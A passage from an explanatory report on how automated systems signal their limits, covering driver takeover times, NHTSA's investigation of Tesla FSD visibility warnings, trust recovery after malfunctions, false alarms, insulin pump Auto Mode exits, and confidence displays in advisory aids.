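| 2.5 s | 150 m | 19 m/s (70 km/h) |
| 4 s | 195 m | 15 m/s (55 km/h) |
| 8 s | 315 m | 9 m/s (33 km/h) |

A driver who is watching the road may see the stationary car before the camera detects it, and brake without any signal. If the fog hides the car from her too, she would be driving too fast even without the aid. The signal matters most when the camera detects less than she can see, or when she has stopped watching the road.

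### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of measurements, covering 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or above, with 4,556 participants. Takeover time here runs from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

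2.5 seconds is a reasonable figure for an average driver in an average experiment. Comparisons within studies, where the researchers changed one thing and kept the rest the same, are more useful. The starred rows are based on five or fewer studies.

| What changed | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer lead time | +1.35 s |
| Driver holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
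| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Driver could anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request given, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request only* | −1.41 s |

The first row shows the strangest result. Giving drivers more time makes them slower, most likely because they use the time they have. The longest average in the collection, nearly 20 seconds, came from drivers given a 60-second countdown. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found the same pattern at short lead times. Drivers took over in an average of 1.14 seconds when given three seconds, and 3.04 seconds when given seven. Takeover time therefore depends on both how quickly drivers can act and how quickly they feel they must, so a designer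 can't tell from it how long drivers need.

Participants who had already taken over once were a second faster the next time. On a real road, the first takeover may come after months of uneventful driving, so it is safer to design for the slower, first-time figure.

Mean response times don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of slides on the same work, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that individual times could have been much longer than these means, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. In a 2018 study by Li and colleagues, older drivers who were reading when a request came in light traffic had a mean of 4.33 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail on the slow side and is common for response times, roughly one driver in 20 would take more than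 7.8 seconds and one in 100 more than 10. A lead time equal to the mean would be too short for nearly half of the group.

*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) trained a machine-learning model on Zhang and colleagues' data to predict takeover times from the circumstances. It first removed the 19.79-second mean as an outlier; every other mean was 8.7 seconds or less. The model predicts how long similar drivers take on average under given conditions, which is not enough information to time a signal for a particular driver.

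*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found no agreed takeover time that would suit every situation. In 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, the average time was 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the mostly simulated studies. The manufacturers' average is not good evidence of how quickly ordinary drivers take over, because the people in those cars were probably trained test drivers who were watching the road, and many of the takeovers may have been simple.

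### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Researchers define the end of a takeover differently. Liang and colleagues explain that some measure until the driver is physically ready, with hands back on the wheel or a button pressed. Others measure until the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. In two studies they cite, the time to become physically ready did not change significantly between situations, perhaps because getting ready is close to a reflex. The time to the first deliberate input grows when the situation is harder.

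Neither measure shows that the driver understands what is happening. She may brake because the chime startled her, before she has worked out whether the danger is in front or in the next lane. Drivers can also look straight at an obstacle and still crash, as 28% did in the test-track experiments.

Reviewers recommend lead times much longer than average takeover times, which suggests that a lot has to happen besides reaching for the controls. Zhang and colleagues report that Radlmayr and Bengler, in a 2015 review, considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and that Walch and colleagues, in a 2017 review, considered ten seconds adequate. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in ten seconds. It can give that much notice before a mapped motorway section ends, but not before it reaches a stopped vehicle that its camera first detects at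 80 metres.

Recordings from real roads show that danger often keeps growing after the driver takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 aids. Excluding planned manoeuvres such as turns, lane changes and stops at red lights left 6,206. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the aid disengaged. These drivers were evidently responding to the road or to the aid's behaviour, and would have learned nothing new from a signal at disengagement.

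In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the aid disengaged. Wang and Zhou found that in 78.5% of cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the aid disengaged.

Taking over did not necessarily make things worse, because a car that is closing on another usually keeps closing until the brakes have had time to work, whoever is in control. If designers measure lead time only up to the moment the driver takes control, they leave out the next second or so, when the gap may be at its most dangerous. It would be sensible to keep automatic emergency braking and collision warnings running through the handover, if the fault has not disabled them.

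Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the lead time rises above what the driver needs, but get worse if it is much too long. They cite a 2022 study by Huang and Pitts, which noted that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. Some of these requests will be false alarms, because the further ahead a limit is, the less reliably the car can predict whether it will apply.

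Their proposed solution is an adaptive lead time:

lead time = predicted takeover time + buffer

A driver with a phone in her hand would get an earlier request than one who is watching the road. This is sensible in principle, but the curve it relies on is qualitative, and the review doesn't give the number of seconds beyond which more time does harm. The prediction also has to be right for drivers who are slow to respond, and they are the hardest to predict.

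### Asking drivers to watch before asking them to act

A car can also signal in two stages, first asking the driver to watch the road and then, only if necessary, asking her to take over. The car can make the early request on weak evidence because a false one takes only a few seconds of the driver's attention. This request works like the amber message in the graded alarm, but it also tells the driver what to do.

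Zhang and colleagues' average does not cover such designs, because they excluded studies in which the takeover request and the critical event came at different moments. In those studies, nobody could tell which one the driver had responded to. They did find that drivers take over about half a second sooner when they can anticipate the request, which is some indirect support.

More direct evidence comes from *Beyond Mere Take-Over Requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a simulator experiment in which 41 participants did a visual task by hand while the car drove itself towards zebra crossings. In one condition, the car issued a request to monitor the road 12 seconds before the crossing, then a takeover request five seconds before it if pedestrians were crossing. In the other, the car issued only the takeover request, also five seconds before the crossing.

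Drivers responded to the early request by looking at the road. They then took over sooner and kept a longer minimum time to collision than drivers who received only the takeover request. They also reported less workload and more trust.

The early request helped, but the experiment can't show that two stages are better than one early stage, because drivers with both requests had 12 seconds' notice that something might happen and the others had five seconds. A fairer test would compare the two-stage design with a single takeover request 12 seconds ahead. Two stages might still do better, since a car that required a takeover at every crossing would be exhausting to use.

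Another risk is that drivers will treat the second request as the one that counts. He and colleagues found that drivers with a perfectly reliable warning stopped acting on early clues in the traffic. A driver who has learned that "take over" always follows "watch the road" when there is real danger may watch the road and wait for the second message. That message may never come if the aid has not detected the hazard.

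The idea poses another problem for Level 2 aids, because the driver is already supposed to be watching. A "monitor now" message suggests that she didn't need to watch until it appeared. Wording that states what is wrong, such as "Camera view poor: slow down", avoids this and gives her something to do.

### Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. It relies only on cameras to detect the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA has been investigating since 2024 whether the system does this, and whether the warning comes in time.

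The investigation began with four crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of poor visibility from conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. At that stage it described the possible defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility.

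On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, and extended it to an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had identified nine crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the problem as a failure to detect the degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately, whereas the earlier focus was on how the car drove.

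In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed, Tesla's FSD system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until "immediately before the crash occurred", or both. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. When the alert came just before impact, the system had recognised the problem, but an alert that leaves no time to brake helps the driver little more than no alert at all.

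Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency's concern covers both the original system and the updated one.

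Nine crashes can't show how often the warnings fail. NHTSA looked for crashes in poor visibility, so its list leaves out cases in which a timely alert led the driver to slow down. NHTSA also believes crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently. The agency is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

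NHTSA then asked Tesla for the missing numbers in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July. Parts of the letter cover the same decisions as this section. For each kind of poor visibility in which FSD hands control to the driver, NHTSA asked for the time from when the obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged, from detection until the driver gets an alert, and from the alert until FSD disengages.

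Those intervals matter because the car keeps moving. If recognition took two seconds and the alert followed one second later, a car at 30 metres per second would have travelled 90 metres before the driver was alerted. Her 2.5-second reaction time and the braking distance would bring the total to 240 metres.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks what confidence threshold triggers each alert, and how many true and false positives and negatives the detection software produced in testing. It also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, and what trade-offs Tesla observed. A change that reduces needless braking on clear days could also make the system slower to recognise real fog. NHTSA also requests monthly mileage, which it could use with the error rates to begin to estimate how often the system misses a degraded state.

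In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. There could be a good reason, since a designer might well replace a chime that was mostly false alarms with a quieter message. But in the few studies that Zhang and colleagues could compare, drivers responded to a visual request 1.41 seconds later than to a sound, and a car at 30 metres per second travels another 42 metres in that time. Most of those studies used simulators, and the delay may be shorter for a driver who is already watching the road. A driver who is looking away may not see a silent yellow message at all.

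Tesla holds that the driver remains responsible. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, relaying Reuters, says the company describes FSD as an aid that requires drivers to pay attention and intervene when necessary. Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that a technique it calls "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If that is right, cars with the technique no longer have some of these limits and need no signal for them. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars and software versions that use the technique.

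The argument about responsibility is correct but incomplete. FSD is a Level 2 aid, so it is not required to give the driver lead time, and a driver in thick fog can see that it is foggy. But she can't tell what the camera is picking up, and NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they had to act. The letter also quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Replying to someone who had said that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, he wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed him would have had little reason to expect a limit.

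Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash in October, described the investigation as still under way. By early December, no answers had become public, there had been no recall, and the investigation had not been closed. NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, which would mean a decision by about September 2027. NHTSA's concerns about the warnings are still preliminary findings, and the agency has not ruled that the system is defective.

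## What the signal does to trust and to later intervention

A driver who gets a limit signal in good time and copes with it will probably use the same aid again the next day. She has learned that the aid can fail, which may lower her trust in it, but also that it can detect and report a failure, which may raise it. It isn't obvious which effect will be stronger, or whether she will step in any sooner next time.

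### How far trust falls and how soon it returns

Kraus and colleagues (2019), at Ulm University in Germany, ran two simulator studies on this question. In one, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while riding along a motorway in a Level 3 car that overtook other vehicles by itself. The researchers paused the drive after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres and asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 7. Between the third and fourth ratings, the car malfunctioned for 16 participants. It gave a visual and an audible signal, switched on its right indicator, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. These 16 then drove manually until the automation was available again.

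The other study, with 47 people, repeated the malfunction but varied what people knew beforehand. Half learned that glare and reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and they also went through a malfunction and safe stop during practice. The other half learned only that the car would enter a safe mode if something went wrong.

| Group | Before the malfunction | Just after | One manoeuvre later | End of the drive |
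|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31-person study, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| 31-person study, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| 47-person study, malfunction, little information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| 47-person study, malfunction, causes explained and stop practised | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

Trust fell after the malfunction and recovered within one overtaking manoeuvre. By the end of the drive, it was not significantly lower than in the comparable group whose car had worked throughout. Participants who knew the causes and had practised the stop showed no significant drop. Hearing about the car's weaknesses did not make people warier at the start. Participants gave similar trust ratings before the main drive, 5.19 with the explanation and 5.33 without.

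The size of the drop in the 31-person study is a little uncertain because the questionnaire had seven questions just after the malfunction and five at the earlier and later measurements. The group with no malfunction also gave ratings 0.11 lower at that point, so about half a point is a fairer estimate of the malfunction's effect than the full 0.63.

The 47-person study gave participants the explanation and practice together, so it can't separate their effects. In the other study, everyone also practised a malfunction and safe stop, but without hearing the cause, and trust still fell. Practice alone was evidently not enough to prevent that, which leaves the explanation, or the two together.

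The four groups in the 47-person study were small, with 11 to 13 people each. The researchers tested each group for a dip separately, and a significant dip in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show a significant difference between the groups. The stakes were also low, because the car dealt with the malfunction by itself and the worst a participant could do was crash a simulator and lose a game score.

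Above all, the researchers measured trust, not intervention. A driver could rate her trust at 5.9 and still take over late. A general rating also can't show whether she learned the right lesson, in this case to watch the car more closely only beside a white truck. Beggiato and Krems's drivers did learn something that specific from the problems they ran into.

The 31-person study also included two takeover requests, which the car made because it had reached a limit, not because it had malfunctioned. Trust dipped after the early request and recovered. After the late one it kept falling, from 5.72 to 5.02 in the group with no malfunction and from 5.99 to 5.50 in the group that had experienced one. Repeated requests may wear trust down even though one well-handled fault does not. But participants gave only one rating after the automation resumed, and the study ended soon after the late request,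 so trust may not have had time to recover.

### Why use recovers more slowly than reliability

Process-control experiments tracked trust for longer and also recorded what people did. Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers. The faults Lee introduced affected trust over several trials, even when the faults were brief.

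Whether operators used the automation depended on both their trust in it and their confidence that they could do the job themselves. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general leaning for or against automation accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in use of the three controllers.

A small invented example shows why use can lag behind reliability. Suppose that an operator's trust after each run is a blend of old trust and new evidence, all on a scale of 0 to 100:

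trust after the run = 0.7 × trust before + 0.3 × performance in the run

The controller normally performs at 90, and the operator's trust in it is also 90. A fault cuts performance to 20 for one run, and trust drops to 69. If the operator watches the controller work normally again, trust rises to 75, 80 and 83 over the next three runs. An operator who rates his own skill at 81 will therefore not hand back control until he has seen three good runs, even though the controller was fully reliable again after the faulty one.

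An operator who has switched to manual control may never see that the controller has improved, because it is no longer doing anything he can observe. His trust stays at 69 however good the controller has become. Drivers can have the same problem with adaptive cruise control (ACC). In Seppelt and Lee's study, they were slow to return to ACC after rain had interrupted its radar. A display that showed the radar tracking the car ahead before the driver restarted ACC would give some evidence that the system works, which the message "Adaptive cruise available: press to restart" does not. Nobody seems to have tested such a display.

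Lower trust also changes how people supervise automation. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators more often checked the automation they distrusted. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found the same relationship in a similar simulation, and found a strong link between trust and use. Their operators also lost trust at any sign of incompetence, even one that had no effect on the plant's output.

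A limit signal could make a driver watch more closely and so intervene better next time, or it could make her stop using the aid, leaving no need to intervene. Körber's training experiment is consistent with the idea that drivers who trust an aid less take over more quickly, but it changed trust through instruction rather than a limit signal. A direct test would be to signal a limit to drivers, let their trust recover, and then time their response to a different hazard.

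### When many of the alarms are false

The cleanest evidence on how wrong signals change behaviour comes from a laboratory experiment. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if its value left a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. The value went out of range in half of the 80 trials.

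Eight students worked without help, and the others had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. The aid was perfect for one group. For the other two it was right in 60% of trials, and its errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for the other. The researchers told these students which kind of error to expect.

| | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
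|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were true | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Silent trials with no failure | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Mean response to a true alert | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Students agreed with the aid when it was wrong | n/a | 35% of false alarms | 5% of misses |

False alarms reduced compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alert as students with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge before believing the alert. They were also slower than the group with no aid and worse at telling failures from normal readings. Misses did not reduce compliance, as students whose aid missed most failures responded to its few alerts as fast as anyone.

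More surprisingly, students whose aid gave false alarms did not fully rely on it when it was silent. By Meyer's reasoning, they should have ignored the gauge until the aid alerted them and given the joystick their full attention, because an aid that never misses a failure can be trusted completely when it is silent, however many false alarms it gives. Yet their average tracking error before any alert or failure was 243, compared with 131 or less for students with a perfect aid or none at all. Students whose aid missed failures had good reason to keep looking at the gauge, and their error averaged 182. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant, so false alarms harmed reliance about as much as misses did, and not demonstrably more.

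Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. Frequent alerts may have broken the students' concentration. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so the students may have concluded that the aid was generally poor without separating its two kinds of error. Or they may have been glancing at the gauge to be ready to judge the next alert, in which case they had not stopped trusting the aid when it was silent.

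The experiment had about eight students per group, and its aid was wrong 40% of the time, which is more often than most users encounter. But more than half of the aid's alerts were true, compared with about a third in the fog example.

Whether the loss of reliance matters depends on the user's job. The students wasted attention on a gauge that did not need it. But a driver using a Level 2 aid is supposed to be watching the road anyway, so false limit signals could do some good if they make her watch more when the aid gives no signal. The slower response to a true signal would still be a serious drawback. If the delay were the same on the road, a car moving at 30 metres per second would travel about 40 metres further in the extra 1.3 seconds found in this experiment.

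### When silence sounds like an all-clear

If an aid signals when something is wrong, its silence suggests that nothing is. Relying on that silence is sensible if the aid detects everything. When it doesn't, operators may fail to react to a dangerous situation because the computer has raised no alarm, as Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) describe in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* They call this "apparent" over-reliance because the label can hide several different causes. For example, the operator might have missed the danger without a computer too.

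Ordinary experience encourages this inference. In the fog example, the sensitive detector misses 5 of 100 degraded minutes, but degraded minutes are so rare that silence is correct more than 99.9% of the time. A driver will therefore learn, correctly, that silence nearly always means the camera is fine. Once she is in fog, however, the relevant figure is the 5% miss rate, which she has almost no opportunity to learn.

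A reliable limit signal may strengthen users' inference that no signal means no fault. The malfunctioning car in the Ulm studies announced its fault every time, and trust may have recovered quickly partly because participants learned that they could count on an announcement. Kraus and colleagues did not test what would have happened if the next fault had been silent. In the study by He and colleagues, drivers had a warning that never failed, and they never acted before the event began. This suggests that drivers facing a silent fault might also wait for a warning.

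People can learn not to trust an aid's silence. The students whose aid missed failures accepted its silence in only 5% of the cases where it had missed one. But they had heard beforehand that it would miss failures, and it then missed 32 of 40. A driver told once that her car "may not detect all conditions" gets a vaguer warning and far less practice.

### When one function fails and the others still work

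If the radar loses its view and the ACC stops, the driver may also trust the steering aid less. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describe two strategies she might follow. Under a component-specific strategy, she loses trust only in the ACC. Under a system-wide strategy, she treats the aids as one system, so a fault in any of them lowers her trust in all of them. Lopez et al. consider it unresolved which strategy users of such cars follow.

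Laboratory results are mixed. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying an unmanned aircraft. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to merge their experience of both aids into one impression of the whole system's reliability rather than judge each aid separately.

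Such merging does harm in two ways. If one aid is always right and the other is right 70% of the time, a person who treats both as 85% reliable will waste effort checking the good aid and will check the poor one too little. Unearned trust can spread to functions that don't work, though designers tend to worry about distrust spreading to functions that still do.

Muir and Moray found that distrust spread less widely. When one function of an automatic component performed badly, operators lost trust in another function of the same component, but not in a separate component of the same plant.

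The difference may come from how similar the aids were. Keller and Rice's participants had two aids doing the same kind of job on two gauges, and little attention left to tell them apart. The operators in the plant worked with components that did visibly different things. If this is the reason, drivers could respond like either group. ACC and lane keeping do different jobs, but many drivers switch them on together and see them side by side in the same display.

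Some spread of distrust is also correct. In the rain example, the ACC and the collision warning depend on the same radar, so a driver who loses trust in both has understood the fault better than one who blames only the ACC. The steering aid uses a camera, so her trust in it should depend on whether the camera has a clear view. Ideally, distrust would spread only to functions that share the affected sensor. The rewritten rain message names the functions that are unavailable and those that still work, and it would be easy to test whether this stops drivers from distrusting the steering aid.

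### Insulin pumps that leave automatic mode

Participants in these experiments received limit signals for an hour or two, whereas people with an automated insulin pump receive them for months and can stop using the device whenever they like.

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin and have to supply it themselves. The MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in September 2016, was the first commercial device to automate part of this task. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and in "Auto Mode" the pump continuously adjusts the background dose of insulin in response. The user still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal. According to Medtronic's *About Auto Mode*, the user must also calibrate the sensor with a blood test at least every 12 hours, and preferably three or four times a day. The pump alerts the user if it needs a reading to stay in Auto Mode.

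*Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*, a trial of two insulins in the 670G, describes several things that can end Auto Mode. The system exits if glucose stays above 300 mg/dL for an hour or above 250 for three hours. It also exits if it runs for too long at the highest or lowest automatic dose, after an interim hour and a half on a "safe" background dose. Of the 1,194 exits recorded in the trial, high glucose accounted for 30%, the dose limits for 28%, and users switching Auto Mode off for 14%. The researchers could not identify a reason for more than a quarter of the exits, and the users may well not have known the reason either.

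Exits from Auto Mode were frequent. In *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues (2019) followed 105 children aged 7 to 13 for three months. The children averaged 5.8 exits each per week, mostly because of prolonged high glucose, failed sensor checks or missed calibrations. They still spent a median of 81% of the time in Auto Mode, their glucose control improved, and none had a severe episode of low blood sugar. Exits seem to become less frequent with practice. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, they fell from 8.4 a week in the first fortnight to 4.2 in the third month.

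Outside trials, many users stopped using Auto Mode. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) describes a study by Cari Berget and colleagues of 92 children and young adults. They used Auto Mode 65.5% of the time in the first month and 51.2% by the sixth, and 28 of them had stopped using it altogether. In a later conference abstract, Berget reported that 49% had stopped by 12 months. In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019) followed 79 people aged 9 to 61 and found that 33% had stopped by 12 months, most of them within three months.

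The reasons people gave for stopping point more towards the work involved than towards repeated signals wearing away their trust. Of the 26 who had stopped in Lal and colleagues' study, 16 blamed problems with the sensor, and only three mentioned fear of low blood sugar, the reason closest to distrust of the automation. Alarms and calibration were major complaints. Berget likewise pointed to users' perceived workload, and the questionnaires in that study showed no change in fear or distress. A user can believe that Auto Mode controls her glucose better than she does and still be unwilling to get up at three in the morning to keep it running. Neither study measured trust in the pump directly.

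Of the 28 young people who gave up Auto Mode in Berget's study, 21 also stopped wearing the sensor, although it is useful without Auto Mode. Distrust or annoyance may have spread from Auto Mode to the sensor. Either may equally have started with the sensor, since Auto Mode can't run without it, and Berget thought sensor use might be the limiting factor in success with the whole system.

The exits are also probably more common for people whose diabetes is hardest to control, because high glucose triggers them. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, a review, reports preliminary evidence that people who start with worse control later use the automation less, possibly because it takes them more work, although they have the most to gain.

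Clinics got very different results with the same sort of device. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, only 10 of 71 children stopped, and nearly all had used a glucose sensor before. *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* reports no dropouts after a year, with Auto Mode running 85.6% of the time. That clinic selected its patients and had them wear the sensor alone for a week before adding the automation, but it isn't clear from the study how much each step contributed. Something other than distrust may also have raised the dropout figures, since a rival company released a better sensor during the year of Lal and colleagues' study.

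Medtronic's next pump, the 780G, leaves automatic mode much less often. In its main trial, *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, participants averaged 1.2 exits a week, about a quarter of them overnight. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* found 0.9 a week among 4,120 users, who spent 94% of the time in automatic mode. Users chose more than half of those exits, and the pump forced 0.4 a week.

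Those figures come from different groups of people, and averages across a device's users can leave out those who have stopped using it. A crossover trial gives a fairer comparison because the same people used both pumps. Healio's *Next-generation artificial pancreas user-friendly option for teens with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports that participants spent 86% of the time in automatic mode with the newer pump and 75% with the 670G, a smaller improvement than the separate studies suggest.

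Other recent systems show a similar pattern. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*, a review, found that the median time users spent in automation was above 80% for the 780G and for each of three competing systems. In *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, 4 of 80 young people gave up their pumps within six months, though the study counted only those who went back to injections, not those who switched the automation off. The newer pumps also control glucose better and require less from users, so fewer exits from automation can't be given sole credit for their success. If users resent a signal, it still makes sense for the designer to ask whether the aid could cope with the limit before trying to improve the wording.

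The pumps record every exit from automatic mode, and the review of psychological effects suggests that exits and use in the first one to three months could identify people who are having difficulty. A clinic could then call a family whose pump exits eight times a week, find out whether the cause is calibration, high glucose or a sensor that keeps falling off, and help before they stop using the device.

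## Limits on aids that advise: diagnosis, prediction and chatbots

When an insulin pump leaves automatic mode, someone has to take over the dosing. A program that suggests a diagnosis leaves the decision to the doctor, so she has nothing to take over when it signals that it has reached a limit. She can ignore the signal without any immediate consequence.

Bad advice also looks much like good advice. When adaptive cruise control (ACC) brakes too weakly, the driver can see the car ahead getting closer. But a wrong diagnosis appears in the same format as a right one, and a chatbot can write as fluently about a nonexistent drug as about a real one. The user may not discover the error for weeks, if ever. A limit signal may be the only clue she gets, and it has to change how much weight she gives to that particular answer.

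### Explaining errors and showing confidence

In experiments published in 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students at first assumed the aid was reliable. Once they had seen it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they had heard an explanation of why it might err. The explanation increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it.

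Explaining why the aid could err increased people's reliance on it. This was an improvement when the aid was good, but reliance also rose when the aid did not deserve it. A person who learns, for example, that shadows can fool a detector may find its errors easier to forgive, but still doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. Something similar may have happened in the Ulm driving studies, where participants who knew what could confuse the sensors kept their trust after the car malfunctioned.

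McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested the effect of showing users how confident an aid is in the case at hand. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw continual updates of its confidence.

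The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their initial response when it wasn't working. Such reversals matter because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite control movements, so a pilot who persists with the wrong diagnosis makes things worse.

Both groups had been told something true about the aid's reliability, so the comparison is fairer than one between a group given information and a group given none. A confidence display can help in this way only if the aid's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Pilots would have done worse with an aid that showed high confidence when it was wrong, and uncertainty displays in cars have had mixed results even when the uncertainty was real.

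### Stating a condition or commanding an action

An icing aid can present the same diagnosis in two ways. A status display shows the condition, such as "ice on the tail", while a command display shows the pilot what to do about it, such as "raise the flaps".

Sarter and colleagues compared status displays with command displays in a study of 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle icing, but when the information was wrong, pilots with an aid did worse than those without one. The harm was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. The researchers concluded that status displays may be the better choice unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

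Groups of nine are small, but the result makes sense. A command lets a pilot act without working out what to do, while a pilot who reads "ice on the tail" still has to work that out and may notice in the process that the aircraft isn't behaving as if its tail were iced.

This doesn't rule out putting "Control speed and distance yourself" at the top of a car's message, because the car detects that its ACC has switched off, and the driver has to control her speed whatever the cause. "Raise the flaps" is right only if the diagnosis is right. An advisory aid that has reached a limit can still safely give commands that don't depend on its diagnosis, such as "Examine the patient again".

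Programs that learn from examples can be very accurate on cases like those they learned from and much less accurate on others, such as images from a new scanner or patients with a rare disease. The result for unfamiliar icing bears on this weakness only indirectly, because the conditions were unfamiliar to the pilots and not necessarily to the aid. In practice, though, the same cases will often be unfamiliar to both. A disease that is rare in the training data is usually also rare in a doctor's experience, so she may rely on the aid most where it is least accurate.

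### How an aid declines a case

An aid that abstains usually passes the case to a person, which researchers call selective prediction or deferral. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, describe a system for camera traps, which photograph wildlife whenever something moves nearby. About seven in ten of the pictures contain no animal, because wind or heat triggered the camera. The system sorts them in three steps:

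1. A model gives each picture a score from 0 to 1, according to how confident it is that an animal is present.
2. The system compares the score with two thresholds. Above the upper one it records "animal", and below the lower one it records "empty".
3. If the score falls between the thresholds, the system sends the picture to a person.

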